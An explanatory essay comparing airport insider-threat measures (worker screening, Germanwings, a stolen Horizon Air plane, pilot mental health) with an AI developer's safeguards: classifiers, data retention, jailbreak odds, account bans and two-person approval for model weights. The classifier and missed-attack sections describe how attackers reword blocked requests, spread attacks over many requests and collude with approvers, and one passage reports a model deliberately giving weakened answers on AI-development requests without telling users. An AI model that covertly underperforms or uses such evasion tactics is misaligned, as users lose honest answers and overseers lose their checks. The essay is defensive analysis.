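A later case suggests that the FAA's old worry about drug smugglers carrying bombs was realistic. *Considerations for Full Employee Screening at Airports* (Houston, Kair and colleagues, 2026) describes a federal sting at Dallas-Fort Worth between 2016 and 2018, in which airline employees smuggled what they believed was methamphetamine. One supervisor agreed to transport what he thought were plastic explosives.

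### Searching everyone or searching at random

After the Atlanta arrests, Senator Charles Schumer and the Brooklyn district attorney called for airports to search every worker on every entry. The European Union comes close. Its basic aviation security regulation, 300/2008, requires airports to screen staff whenever they enter the "critical parts" of a restricted area, which include the places where screened passengers wait and checked bags pass. In the rest of the restricted area, the regulation requires only continuous random checks.

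Some US airports also search nearly every worker. Miami has done so since 1999, when federal agents arrested dozens of airline and catering workers there in a drug case. Houston and colleagues interviewed 26 US airports and found that nine of the 17 major hubs had *full screening*, which means searching nearly all workers but exempting people such as police officers and firefighters on a call. Only one of the seven regional airports and neither of the two smaller airports had it.

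After Atlanta, TSA asked its Aviation Security Advisory Committee, whose members represent airports, airlines, labour and other affected groups, to study the question. The committee concluded in 2015 that searching everyone would not be a "silver bullet", as HSToday reported. It reasoned that a search can find a weapon but can't reveal a worker's intentions, and that the cost would draw money away from other protections. It preferred random searches frequent enough that a worker could expect one at any time.

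The committee's members included the organisations that would have to pay for full screening, so they had an interest in rejecting it. GAO's *Airport Worker Screening* (2021) notes that TSA's studies since 2008 had reached much the same conclusion as the committee. In the only direct trial, in 2008, TSA compared full and random searches at seven of about 450 airports, but GAO found the trial too limited to show which was more cost-effective.

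TSA estimated in 2020 that full screening would cost $2.9 billion to $3.6 billion to set up and $2.5 billion to $3.1 billion a year to run. The annual cost works out at roughly $1,400 to $1,700 for each of the 1.8 million workers. The estimate included scanners, floor space, staff, dogs and the value of workers' time in the queue. TSA called full screening feasible, but only by assuming an "unconstrained environment". GAO objected that some airports have no room for search lanes or have floors too weak to hold the equipment.

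Small airports have a further difficulty, because the same person may check in passengers, load their bags and return to the desk, crossing the boundary many times in a shift. The case against full screening is weaker at large airports. Houston and colleagues report that many countries have required full screening for years and met little resistance.

### The odds of catching a smuggler

Suppose an airport searches 5% of entries at random, and a smuggler like Harvey makes 17 trips. He has a 95% chance of avoiding a search on each trip, so his chance of never being searched is 0.95¹⁷, or about 42%, and his chance of being searched at least once is about 58%.

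Searchers also miss things. If they find the guns in 80% of searches, his chance of being caught on each trip is 4% (0.05 × 0.8). His chance of being caught within 17 trips is 1 − 0.96¹⁷, or about 50%. The table shows how this chance changes with the number of trips and the share of entries searched.

| Share of entries searched | Caught on first trip | Caught within 5 trips | Caught within 17 trips |
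|---|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 4% | 18% | 50% |
| **20%** | 16% | 58% | 95% |
| **100%** | 80% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Random searches are therefore much better at ending a long-running smuggling operation than at stopping a single bomb. At a 5% search rate, an attacker who needs only one trip would get through 96% of the time. This is the best argument for full screening, and it is easy to miss when results are averaged over many trips.

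The figures assume that each search is independent. If one searcher misses a hiding place, the next probably will too, so repeated searches are less useful than the table suggests. On the other hand, the table leaves out people who never start smuggling because they fear a search.

Random searches take much less of honest workers' time than full screening. A worker who enters four times a shift for 230 shifts a year makes 920 entries. At a 5% rate, she would be searched about 46 times, which would take 23 minutes a year at 30 seconds per search. Full screening would take her almost eight hours a year, not counting queues.

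These odds depend on the smuggler not knowing when a search is coming. At an airport with 20 equally busy doors, a single search team covers 5% of entries wherever it stands. If the team always stands at the same door, the smuggler uses another, and his risk falls to zero while the airport's records still show a 5% search rate. Moving the team to a random door each morning helps only until somebody texts him a warning. If warnings let him avoid three out of four searches, his chance of being caught within 17 trips drops from 50% to about 16%.

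An airport can reduce this problem by moving the team often and selecting people only once they have reached the door and can't turn back. TSA has searched workers at random since 2007, and its current software generates random times and places for these searches. The ICAO standard requires airports to use explosives-detection methods either continuously or unpredictably. In 2020 the United States formally told ICAO that its practices differed from the revised standard, but said its several layers of security achieved the same result.

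### The 2023 order and the lawsuit

In October 2020, TSA proposed an order that would require airports to do more of the searching themselves, and it invited comments only from airport operators. It heard from 170 of them and from trade groups, and nearly all had concerns. TSA issued the order in April 2023 with few substantive changes.

The TSA's order requires airports to carry out random searches of workers, and their belongings, as they enter secured areas, and to buy and use equipment that detects explosives, as the federal appeals court explained in *City of Billings v. Transportation Security Administration* (Srinivasan, 2025). The order took effect in September 2023 and covers airports where at least 250,000 passengers board, according to the *Letter to TSA re Aviation Worker Screening Rule* (2023), in which the Office of Senator Daines complained about the burden on Montana's airports.

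ACI-NA (2023), the trade association for North American airports, said it did not oppose inspecting workers but wanted TSA to do it or pay for it. It called the costs considerable without giving a figure. TSA's multibillion-dollar estimate was for full screening, not for this order. Airports that have chosen full screening told Houston and colleagues that they had spent from several million dollars to more than $25 million setting it up, and staff were usually the largest continuing expense.

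ACI-NA also worried that workers might sue airports over unconstitutional searches, and that victims of an attack might sue if a searcher had missed the weapon.

The type of equipment also matters. Cunningham (2025), in *No More Failures of Imagination*, says that a swab for traces of explosives takes 10 to 30 seconds and gives a false alarm 20% to 30% of the time. He is president of Liberty Defense, which promotes a competing type of scanner, so his figures deserve some caution. But he is right that a swab for explosives is a poor way to find a gun. An airport that bought only swabbing machines could meet the explosives requirement and still miss a gun smuggler like Harvey.

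In August 2025 the court ruled for the airports on procedure. TSA had relied on a regulation that lets it amend an airport's security programme after consulting that airport. The judges held that an order creating new legal duties across the country needed public notice and comment. Srinivasan pointed out that the workers who would be searched might have offered useful comments. The court did not decide whether TSA could make airports do the work at all.

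The court struck down the order but left it in force until TSA adopts a proper rule or decides that none is needed, because ending the searches at once might have been dangerous. In October 2025, according to AAAE, TSA let airports hold off on the explosives-detection equipment they would have needed by April 2026, but told them to continue their existing searches. AAAE reports that TSA was still drafting the new rule in July 2026, so airports were still searching workers under an order the court had found unlawful.

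### How a classifier checks a request

An AI developer can use software to check every request. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used classifiers for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation* (collecting a model's answers to train a competing model). If a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, answers instead of Fable 5, and Anthropic tells the user. This switch is called a *fallback*.

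Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff revised one of these classifiers. They rewrote its rules for which content to allow or block, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then produced training examples from the rules, retrained the classifier, and tested whether it still caught dangerous requests.

The developer also has to decide how cautious the classifier should be. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a *safety margin*. With a wide margin, the classifier may block a user who only wants help finding a bug in his own program. But Anthropic says the margin limits the damage from many jailbreaks, because one that gets slightly past the boundary reaches only tasks that were unlikely to be harmful.

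A wide margin is easier to accept when the penalty is mild. Suppose 100 of a million sessions are attacks, and the classifiers flag 5% of all sessions, including 99 of the attacks. Only about one in 500 flagged sessions would be an attack. Banning every flagged user would be unreasonable, but most of the harmless users could still get a useful answer from the weaker model.

Anthropic has changed the classifiers several times since the launch:

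| Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| **June 2026:** Fable 5 launches with almost all biology requests blocked | Fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions, on average |
| **End of June:** a new classifier blocks the bypass that Amazon's researchers found | More false alarms in routine coding and debugging |
| **August:** new biology rules | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| **Fable 5.1:** more precise cybersecurity safeguards, and users may look for software flaws | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool |

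The last two reductions apply to different kinds of request, so they can't be combined into a new share of all sessions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says that part of the 60% improvement came from allowing users to search for flaws, which the earlier rules had blocked, so not all of it reflects better accuracy. Writing code to exploit those flaws still triggers a fallback.

In most Claude applications, Fable 5.2 now passes flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, according to Anthropic. Previously, all flagged requests went to the same model.

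### Keeping requests for 30 days

A classifier that checks each request as it arrives may miss an attack spread over many requests. Someone could ask how a hospital's login system works on Monday, how to test a password on Wednesday and how to hide network traffic on Friday. Each question looks ordinary by itself, and the pattern is visible only across all three.

For this reason Anthropic required all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability to be kept for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. It said the data would help it find new jailbreaks and attacks that run across many requests, and reduce false alarms. It promised not to train new models on the data, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

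Airport records served the same purpose in Atlanta. They helped investigators identify Harvey once the police had a lead, though they didn't stop him. The Atlanta case also shows the limit of a 30-day window. Henry travelled about once every two weeks, so records covering 30 days would have included only two or three of his 17 trips. A patient attacker could also spread requests over several months.

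Some businesses can't easily let a supplier keep their data, for example because it includes medical or financial records. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that stores the data on the customer's own cloud and runs automated safety checks on it there. By default, the customer's own staff do any human review. That should work well if a bank wants to catch a dishonest employee, but it would work badly if the customer were a sham firm, because the attackers would be reviewing the alerts.

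Thirty-day retention is still the default for Fable 5.2. Anthropic says eligible customers may use the model with no retention until the new system reaches them. The classifiers can still block these customers' requests as they arrive, but nobody can look for patterns in them later.

### Cheap checks and hard judgements

Checking a request costs far less than searching a worker. If workers average 920 entries a year, TSA's estimate for full screening comes to $1.50 to $1.90 per entry. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million *tokens* (short pieces of text) that a customer sends and $40 per million it produces, so a request of 2,000 tokens with a 500-token answer costs 3.6 cents. Anthropic's first published classifiers of this kind, in early 2025, added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model. Even if today's classifiers add the same percentage to the cost, checking that request would add less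 than a cent.

Using software to check every session still requires many staff if people have to review what it flags. If the software flagged 5% of a million daily sessions, there would be 50,000 cases a day. At five minutes each, the developer would need about 520 reviewers working eight-hour days. Most decisions must therefore be automated, even though they are harder than the ones an airport searcher makes.

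A bag search can reveal a gun no matter who is carrying the bag. The text of a request rarely reveals its purpose as clearly, especially in biology. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the germ the vaccine protects against. Researchers developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. A request about either could come from a drug company or a poisoner, and a poisoner who knows this will imitate a drug company's wording.

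Airports have a smaller version of this problem with tools. A mechanic may need a blade that searchers would treat as a weapon if anyone else carried it, so they have to know who he is and what his job requires. Houston and colleagues advise airports to authorise such tools and keep track of them. The tiers for vetted AI customers similarly let a developer consider the user's job when the request alone isn't enough to decide whether to allow it.

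### Missed attacks

Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful tasks. They found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Another outside group sent single requests for help with cyberattacks, some using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful requests. Within three days of the launch, however, the government had learned of the narrower bypass that Amazon's researchers had found.

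For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. Jailbreak tests show how long the safeguards held out against particular people. They can't show how many real attacks get through, because an attack that the classifier misses doesn't produce a flag to count. An airport can't count the breaches it fails to detect either, as was the case at Atlanta's for seven months.

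Attackers can also make repeated attempts against a classifier, so repetition helps them, whereas at the airport it helped the searchers. One failed attempt would have sent Harvey to prison, but someone whose request triggers a fallback can reword it and try again. If one reworded request in 1,000 gets through, software that tries 5,000 versions has a 99% chance of at least one success.

A developer can change these odds by banning accounts that are flagged repeatedly. If it bans an account after 20 flagged attempts, each account has only about a 2% chance of success, and the attacker will need about 50 accounts on average. Checking identities makes those accounts harder to get. But this rule would also ban honest security researchers, whose normal work can produce that many flags in an afternoon.

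### False alarms and honest researchers

Biologists had the most trouble with Fable 5 at first. Silicon Canals complained that a model marketed for scientific research couldn't explain what a prion was (a misfolded protein that causes brain disease) without switching to the weaker model. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, admitted that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

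The August update mostly helped patients, students and doctors. Anthropic said that Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Anthropic blocks these requests on purpose, so a more accurate classifier won't help scientists in those fields. They need a place in the programme for vetted researchers.

Programmers also lose some performance to the safeguards. On a test of coding tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while the less restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The gap was much smaller on Anthropic's scientific test for version 5.2, so the loss depends heavily on the work. Fable 5.1's classifiers were also still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's, because Anthropic kept a wider margin for the more capable model.

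Fable 5 launched with one further restriction that users couldn't see. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's explanation that Fable 5 would answer some requests about developing advanced AI models rather than trigger a fallback, but that Anthropic would make it less effective at the task without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

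Hiding the restriction makes it harder for an attacker to work around, much as an unannounced search is harder to avoid. But a worker knows when someone has searched her bag, while a researcher who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may blame her own idea and abandon it, or publish a mistaken result. If the fallback is visible, she can rephrase the question, apply for vetted access or use a different model.

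## Guarding against a cleared person who becomes dangerous

According to ICAO's insider toolkit, people who misuse inside access often decide to do so only after they have started the job. Linwei Ding, for instance, had worked at Google for about three years before he began copying its files. ICAO gives no figures, but says many of these people have already come to their managers' attention through poor work or breaches of discipline. That should give employers a chance to step in, but in two aviation cases they didn't, although doctors or relatives could see that something was wrong.

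### The Germanwings co-pilot

On 24 March 2015 a Germanwings Airbus was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf with 150 people on board. Half an hour after take-off the captain left the cockpit. Within 30 seconds the co-pilot had set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. He kept the door locked, and ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing everyone. BEA's *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the final report by France's air accident investigators, concluded that he had planned the crash to kill himself.

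Airlines strengthened cockpit doors after September 2001 to keep attackers out. If both pilots collapse, a crew member outside can type an emergency code, which unlocks the door after 15 seconds if nobody inside responds. But a pilot inside can deny entry by moving a switch, which also disables the keypad for five minutes. On the Germanwings flight, people outside called on the interphone, knocked, and finally struck the door hard.

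According to BEA, the door rules were written without fully considering a threat from inside the cockpit. There had been a recent warning in November 2013, when a captain on a flight over Namibia set his autopilot to descend to the ground while his co-pilot was locked out, and 33 people died. BEA still didn't recommend changing the doors, because it considered an attack by outsiders the greater danger. The door can also help by keeping a disturbed pilot out of the cockpit. In 2012 a JetBlue captain became incoherent and walked out of the cockpit. His first officer brought in an off-duty captain, and passengers restrained the incoherent captain when he tried to get back in.

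The Germanwings co-pilot had passed demanding checks. In 2008 Lufthansa, which owns Germanwings, tested applicants' abilities and personalities and accepted 384 of 6,530 for pilot training, including him. Later that year he developed severe depression and suspended his training. In July 2009 his psychiatrist declared him healthy, and Lufthansa's medical centre gave him a new medical certificate that would become invalid if the depression returned. The aviation doctors who examined him each year knew this and saw no sign of a relapse. The certificate didn't require a psychiatrist to examine him, and none did for the later renewals.

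In December 2014 he began consulting doctors about his sleep and eyesight. On 10 March 2015 one of them suspected psychosis, a loss of contact with reality, and recommended hospital treatment. Two days later the same doctor wrote him a sick note for 19 days, including the day of the crash. He never gave the note to Germanwings. The doctors told no authority, and the pilots who flew with him reported no concerns.

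His last medical examination had been in July 2014, and the next was not due until the following summer. His final illness lasted about four months. If an illness of that length starts at a random time, a yearly examination has a one-in-three chance of falling within it. An examination every three months would always fall within it, but the doctor would still depend largely on what the pilot chose to say.

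### The Horizon Air ground worker

Richard Russell, 28, loaded bags and towed aircraft for Horizon Air at Seattle-Tacoma airport. On 10 August 2018 he stole an empty 76-seat turboprop, flew it for 73 minutes and died when it crashed on a thinly populated island. The FBI found that he crashed deliberately and had no links to terrorism, but could not establish a clear motive, according to Fortune's *Horizon Air Worker Who Stole and Crashed Plane on Island* (2018).

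The US accident investigation agency left the case to the FBI and planned no report of its own, according to accidents.app's *Aviation Accident Summaries*. Much of what the public knows comes from FBI files and an unpublished review for the Port of Seattle, which runs the airport. *Rolling Stone* obtained the review for an article that Pocket republished as *The Sky Thief*.

Russell had a valid badge and had passed at least two FBI background checks. The airport was stricter than most. It limited badges to the areas each worker needed, matched them to fingerprints and searched ramp workers. But Russell was allowed to be where he was and didn't need to smuggle anything in. The aircraft had no ignition key, and nobody had locked it. TSA found that the airline and the airport had met every security requirement, which suggests the requirements were inadequate for this threat.

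Towing an aircraft normally takes two workers, one driving the tug and the other in the cockpit to work the brakes. Russell did it alone. He started the engines, turned the aircraft with the tug, unhooked the tug and ran back aboard as the aircraft began to roll. The aircraft moved off 13 minutes after he first boarded it. The one guard nearby was dealing with a vehicle at a gate.

People close to him were already worried. A week before the theft, he had skipped work and said he felt he was not living up to others' expectations. Two days later, family and friends attempted an intervention, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *FBI releases 567-page document detailing 2018 stolen plane investigation*. They also thought he was drinking more than usual. But KIRO 7 reports that he seemed fine afterwards, and a colleague quoted by WBIR thought he seemed normal three days before the theft.

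A pilot from another airline later told the authorities that he had twice found Russell acting suspiciously. Once, Russell had wanted to watch him prepare an aircraft for flight. Another time, about a year before the theft, Russell and a colleague were in a cockpit "flipping switches". Tow crews had to work in cockpits, and plenty of airport workers are curious about flying, so these incidents sound more alarming in hindsight than they would have at the time.

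### Two people in the cockpit

Three days after the Germanwings crash, EASA recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times or take equivalent measures. When one pilot goes to the toilet, a flight attendant usually comes into the cockpit. If an attendant had been in the Germanwings cockpit, she might not have noticed the co-pilot changing the selected altitude, which took one second. But she could have opened the door when the captain asked, and he would have had several minutes to take control. BEA also thought that another person's presence might interrupt the narrow, fixed thinking common in people about to attempt suicide.

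A second pilot can't always prevent a crash. In 1982 a Japan Airlines captain pushed his aircraft's nose down just before landing, while his co-pilot tried to pull it up. The crash killed 24 people. In 1994 a Royal Air Maroc captain flew into the ground with his co-pilot beside him, killing 44. A co-pilot can respond only after the dangerous act has begun, and near the ground there may be no time to recover.

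The rule also lets another person into the cockpit, and that person might be a threat. An EASA task force considered this in July 2015 and knew of no incident that the practice had caused, although airlines in many countries had used it for years. It recommended keeping the rule and reviewing its benefits after a year. In 2016 EASA let airlines decide whether to keep the rule based on their own risk assessments, and in 2017 Lufthansa and other German airlines dropped it. They argued that the rule meant opening the door more often and exposing the cockpit to more people.

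The evidence available in 2015 favoured keeping the two-person cockpit rule. Pilots alone in the cockpit had crashed two airliners within 16 months, whereas the danger from flight attendants was hypothetical. However, nobody can count the crashes the rule has prevented. It also works only if the attendant knows how to open the door and is willing to defy a pilot.

The Port of Seattle's review proposed a similar rule for the ground, with two-person teams for all work that involves access to aircraft. A staffing rule alone would not be enough, because Russell's job already called for two people and he acted alone. The review said physical safeguards might be possible but could be expensive. A lock that needed two workers' badges would have stopped him unless a colleague had lent him one.

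### Why pilots hide illness

European rules relied on pilots to report their own illnesses between examinations. The Germanwings co-pilot had strong financial reasons not to. He had borrowed about €41,000 for his training. If he became permanently unfit to fly, his employer's insurance would make a single payment of €58,799 but would not replace his salary. He had written in an email that the condition on his medical certificate made it hard to buy better cover. He might have stayed silent even without these reasons, since BEA thought the illness had probably impaired his judgement.

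There is better evidence that other pilots hide depression when reporting it would ground them. Between 1992 and 1997, a US medical advice service took calls from 1,200 pilots whose doctors had diagnosed depression and advised medication. US rules at the time barred pilots from flying on antidepressants.

| What the pilot planned to do | Share of callers | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the medication and keep flying | 60% | 720 |
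| Take it, keep flying and not tell the regulator | 15% | 180 |
| Take sick leave, get treatment and return when cleared | 25% | 300 |

Three-quarters therefore planned to keep flying with an illness or a treatment that the regulator didn't know about. These pilots had chosen to call, so they may not be typical, and some may have changed their minds. A 2003 study found the same secrecy without relying on what pilots said. It identified traces of modern antidepressants in 61 pilots killed in US civil aviation accidents. Only seven had ever reported a psychological condition to the regulator, and only three had reported taking the drugs. The study doesn't show that depression or medication caused the crashes.

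Australia has let pilots fly on antidepressants under medical supervision since 1987. A ten-year study compared 481 aviation medical certificate holders who took these drugs with a similar group who did not. Those taking antidepressants had 18 accidents and 113 minor incidents, and the comparison group had 15 accidents and 131 minor incidents. None of the differences was statistically significant. The numbers are too small to rule out a modest difference in risk, but they don't support a blanket ban. About one person in ten reports having had depression at some time, and hardly any of them are a danger to others.

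BEA also looked at how other industries treat staff who become unfit. At EDF, the French electricity company, a nuclear plant worker who fails a medical check moves to another job on the same pay. Workers' access cards stop working when their medical certificates lapse. French train drivers can lose income if they become unfit, and a manager and a doctor at the railway told BEA that staff worried about the examinations. EDF's doctors were confident that workers would tell them about an illness. The doctors were judging their own system, but EDF workers do have less to lose than train drivers by reporting an illness.

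### Tests, doctors and fellow pilots

EASA's task force wanted every airline pilot to have a psychological evaluation before starting work, and EU rules adopted in 2018 made this compulsory. Such an evaluation would probably not have kept the Germanwings co-pilot out, because he passed his selection tests before he first became ill. Most specialists whom BEA consulted opposed extensive psychiatric testing of all pilots at routine examinations. Sudden psychosis is rare and hard to predict, a determined patient can fake good health, and healthy pilots might be grounded for months awaiting results. The specialists saw more value in regular checks on pilots with a history of mental illness.

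BEA also questioned how much risk the medical rules should tolerate. A common standard accepts about a 1% chance per year that a pilot will become unable to fly, because the other pilot can take over. That reasoning fails if the sick pilot is trying to crash. For disorders that could lead a pilot to do this, BEA suggested a limit of 0.01%, or one pilot in 10,000 per year instead of one in 100. It admitted that airlines might struggle to meet this limit.

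The co-pilot's own doctors had the best chance of stopping him. Under German law, doctors could face up to a year in prison for breaking patient confidentiality. The law made an exception for imminent danger but didn't define the term. Canada, Israel and Norway require doctors to report a patient who threatens public safety. BEA recommended clear rules of this kind for the whole EU, with legal protection for the doctor.

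A pilot who expects his doctor to report him may stop seeing the doctor. BEA knew this and warned that adopting only some of its recommendations could be counterproductive. It wanted compulsory reporting to come with financial protection, a way for pilots to fly while on suitable medication, and *peer support*, in which pilots talk confidentially to trained colleagues.

Germanwings pilots already had access to peer support through a foundation that helped 300 to 400 German airline pilots a year. BEA found no record that the co-pilot had used it. BEA also could not measure how well such programmes work, because they keep few records to protect confidentiality. The 2018 EU rules nevertheless require airlines to give pilots access to a peer support programme. These programmes are cheap and probably help many pilots who would otherwise struggle alone, but an airline can't rely on them to find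 someone who avoids them.

Ground staff get less attention. After Russell's flight, a TSA official said that checking workers' mental health was up to the airline or airport (Cascade PBS, 2018). Horizon had a 24-hour assistance programme for staff. The Port's review proposed offering mental health screening and services to everyone with access to restricted areas. The services are a good idea, but compulsory screening could lead baggage handlers to hide illness, as pilots do.

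### Colleagues, logs and body language

ICAO recommends that airports let staff report worrying behaviour anonymously. This might have helped with Russell if the pilot who saw him flipping switches had reported it at the time. One report would have justified a conversation with Russell and a reminder about what tow crews may touch. His relatives had more serious worries, but they had no obvious person to call at the airline, and he might have lost his job if they had called. BEA therefore suggests telling pilots' families about peer support.

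*Access logs*, the records of who opened which door or logged in to which computer, can reveal suspicious behaviour even when nobody is willing to report it. ICAO advises checking them for people who enter areas they have no need to visit, and suggests comparing login records with the credentials used. At Google, comparing door records with the location of Ding's laptop might have revealed that a colleague had scanned Ding's badge while he was abroad.

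A log is useful only if somebody reads it in time. On the flight to Barcelona that morning, the Germanwings co-pilot selected an altitude of 100 feet several times while the captain was out of the cockpit. The aircraft didn't descend to that altitude because of the autopilot mode, and BEA thought he may have been rehearsing. The aircraft was transmitting its selected altitude by radio, but French controllers' screens didn't yet display it. Even if the controllers had seen the brief changes, they might have thought they were accidental.

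Russell's logs would have been even harder to interpret. WBIR's sources say he was assigned to coordinate loading that day and left his post mid-shift. Software with this information could have raised an alert when he turned up at a remote parking area. But airport workers often help out elsewhere, and security staff would have had perhaps half an hour to find him.

*Behaviour detection*, training staff to recognise suspicious conduct and body language, has the weakest supporting evidence. ICAO recommends it but cites no studies showing that it works. In 2013, GAO examined TSA's programme for passengers and found that, across more than 400 studies, people detected deception from such cues no better or only slightly better than chance.

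Colleagues who see each other every day may be better at spotting a threat than officers watching strangers, but they need a useful list of signs. National Safe Skies Alliance's *Insider Threat Mitigation at Airports* (2021), a guidebook for US airports, shows how hard it is to write one. It lists sweating and poor eye contact among the signs of a thief. It says activists may seem stressed, depressed or energised, and negligent employees may be careless or too eager to please. Most people would show at least one of these signs in a normal month at work. The guidebook also notes that the signs of different threats overlap.

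Its more specific signs, such as asking to work alone, looking for information unrelated to the job and using somebody else's badge, are better because a colleague can describe them and a manager can check them. Reporting these is also fairer to people who are merely anxious, ill or unusual.

### An AI developer's own staff

An employee at an AI company could become dangerous for the same reasons as an airport worker, such as debt, anger, blackmail or a change of beliefs. Because this could happen after she has passed her background check, the company needs controls that work even if she has become dishonest and nobody has noticed.

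*Two-person approval* means that the software blocks an employee's sensitive action until a second employee approves it. Anthropic has required this for access to model weights since May 2025. It can protect better than a second person in a cockpit, because the approver can stop the action before it starts. But if an engineer can copy the weights with an older tool that doesn't require approval, the company is relying on employees to follow a custom, as Horizon did with its tow crews.

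How the approver is chosen also matters. Suppose 20 employees can approve copies of the weights, and two of them are working together for a foreign government. If one of the two requests a copy and can choose her approver, she will pick her accomplice every time. If software chooses at random from the other 19, it will pick the accomplice about 5% of the time. Refusals should go to the security team, so that she can't keep asking until the software picks her accomplice.

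Approval becomes routine when requests are frequent and almost always harmless. An approver who receives three requests a month can phone each requester and ask questions, but one who receives 100 a day has less than five minutes for each, even if she does nothing else, and will soon approve them by habit. The table applies this to a hypothetical developer.

| Action | How often | What a second person can check | Is it worth requiring? |
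|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the full weights to a new location | Rarely | Where they are going, and whether anyone planned the move | Yes |
| Switch off a classifier for one customer | Sometimes | Whether the customer has approval on file | Yes |
| Admit a customer to a high-risk tier | Often | The original evidence and references | Yes, if the second reviewer looks beyond the first one's summary |
| Run an ordinary experiment on a model | Constantly | Very little | No; limit what the experiment can export |
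| Suspend a stolen account | Urgently | Nothing that justifies the delay | No; let one person do it, but require two to restore access |

For frequent, low-risk actions, monitoring logs is a better use of people's time. Software can record every use of the weights and alert the security team to a few unusual events, such as a large transfer at night or a search through projects the employee has never worked on. The logs should be stored where the employees being monitored can't edit them. Reading everyone's email for signs of unhappiness would be far more intrusive and would probably find little.

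AI companies' staff reporting channels are mostly meant for concerns about the company itself. A 2025 California law, for example, requires the largest developers to let certain employees report anonymously if they think the company's activities could cause a catastrophe. An employee worried about a colleague needs a less formal channel, run by people who can offer help as well as investigate. EDF's approach would suit the few staff who can access the model weights. A company could suspend an employee's access during a crisis, move her to other work on the same pay, and tell everyone in advance that it would do this.

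### An approved customer who changes

A corporate customer can become dangerous through a change of ownership, even if no individual's intentions change. Suppose a small penetration-testing firm gets approval to use a restricted model in January. In June the owner sells the firm to someone who wants to break into systems without permission. The firm keeps the same registration number, certificates and account.

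Anthropic's rules for its Cyber Verification Program set no fixed date for customers to renew their approval. A customer can add people up to its limit without applying again. The higher tiers are limited to the team named in the application, but an in-house team has to give only its name, leader and approximate headcount. Its members could apparently all change over a few years without a new review.

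Anthropic could improve on this by asking small testing firms each year for the same proof of recent work that they supply when they apply. But if ownership changes at a random time, an annual review will come six months later on average. Customers should also have to report a new owner or team leader immediately, much as US airports must report changes that affect their security. A dishonest new owner may not report the change, but Anthropic can check company registers itself.

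A stolen account needs a much faster response, which depends on monitoring. By default, customers in the programme must accept data retention and human review of automated warnings. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support that review, so only organisations with an exemption from data retention can use the programme there. Exempt organisations may use every model in the programme for internal work with no data retained. The exemption leaves a bigger gap here than it does on a public model, because these customers are also subject to fewer safeguards.

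Suppose a firm has spent six months testing the security of American banks during office hours, and then its account starts probing a foreign water company at three in the morning. The firm may have a new client, or a thief may have its login. The developer should pause the riskiest requests and telephone a contact it already has on file, because an email to the account's address might go to the thief.

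Anthropic can review, narrow or withdraw a customer's access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Narrowing access lets Anthropic act on a suspicion without closing the firm's whole account. But a firm could still lose its access, and perhaps its main source of income, if an employee admits to losing a laptop. She has much the same reason to keep quiet as a pilot who fears losing his licence. More firms would probably obey rules such as OpenAI's 24-hour reporting deadline for biology customers if developers promised to restore access once the account was secure, and permanently banned only firms that hid the problem.

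## Preventing unauthorised use of equipment already sold or released

Airports and Anthropic have much less power over equipment that belongs to somebody else, such as a light aircraft in a farmer's barn, a private drone or a model that someone has already downloaded. An airport can lock a gate between a worker and a parked airliner, and Anthropic can restrict a suspicious customer's access because the model stays on computers that it or a partner controls.

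### Private aircraft at small airfields

The United States has about 5,000 airports open to the public. Most have no airline flights and no badge office, and many have no complete fence. TSA's voluntary security guidelines for these airfields advise owners to lock the aircraft and its hangar, keep the keys somewhere else, and fit a second lock to the throttle or propeller. New Jersey requires two locks on any aircraft parked there for more than 24 hours.

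Locks work best against opportunists. Colton Harris-Moore, a teenage burglar with no pilot's licence, stole several light aircraft between 2008 and 2010.

The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association also runs a watch scheme called Airport Watch with the TSA. It teaches pilots to notice things like a stranger loading odd cargo, and gives them a national phone number to call. Airports apply the same idea when they require workers to challenge anyone without a badge. The scheme suits small airfields, where the regulars know each other, but it depends on somebody being there.

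Neither measure stops a person who is authorised to have the keys. In September 2022 a man who fuelled aircraft at Tupelo, Mississippi, took a twin-engined plane and threatened to crash it into a Walmart before landing in a field. In February 2010 a man in Austin, Texas, flew his own plane into a tax office, killing himself and one employee. A full four-seat aircraft weighs little more than a tonne, which limits the damage it can do. This is probably why governments have left most of its security to owners.

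### Finding a drone's operator

Drones are cheaper and far more numerous than crewed aircraft. US owners must register any drone that weighs more than 250 grams, and lighter ones used for work. But a registration number on the casing helps the police only if somebody recovers the drone.

*Remote ID* is meant to fix this. It works like a number plate that the drone broadcasts by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth while it flies. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a study by an FAA-funded group of universities, lists the signal's contents as an identifying number, the time, the drone's position, height and speed, and the position of the controller or the take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can pick up the signal, but only the FAA can match the number to a name, and it gives the name to the police on request.

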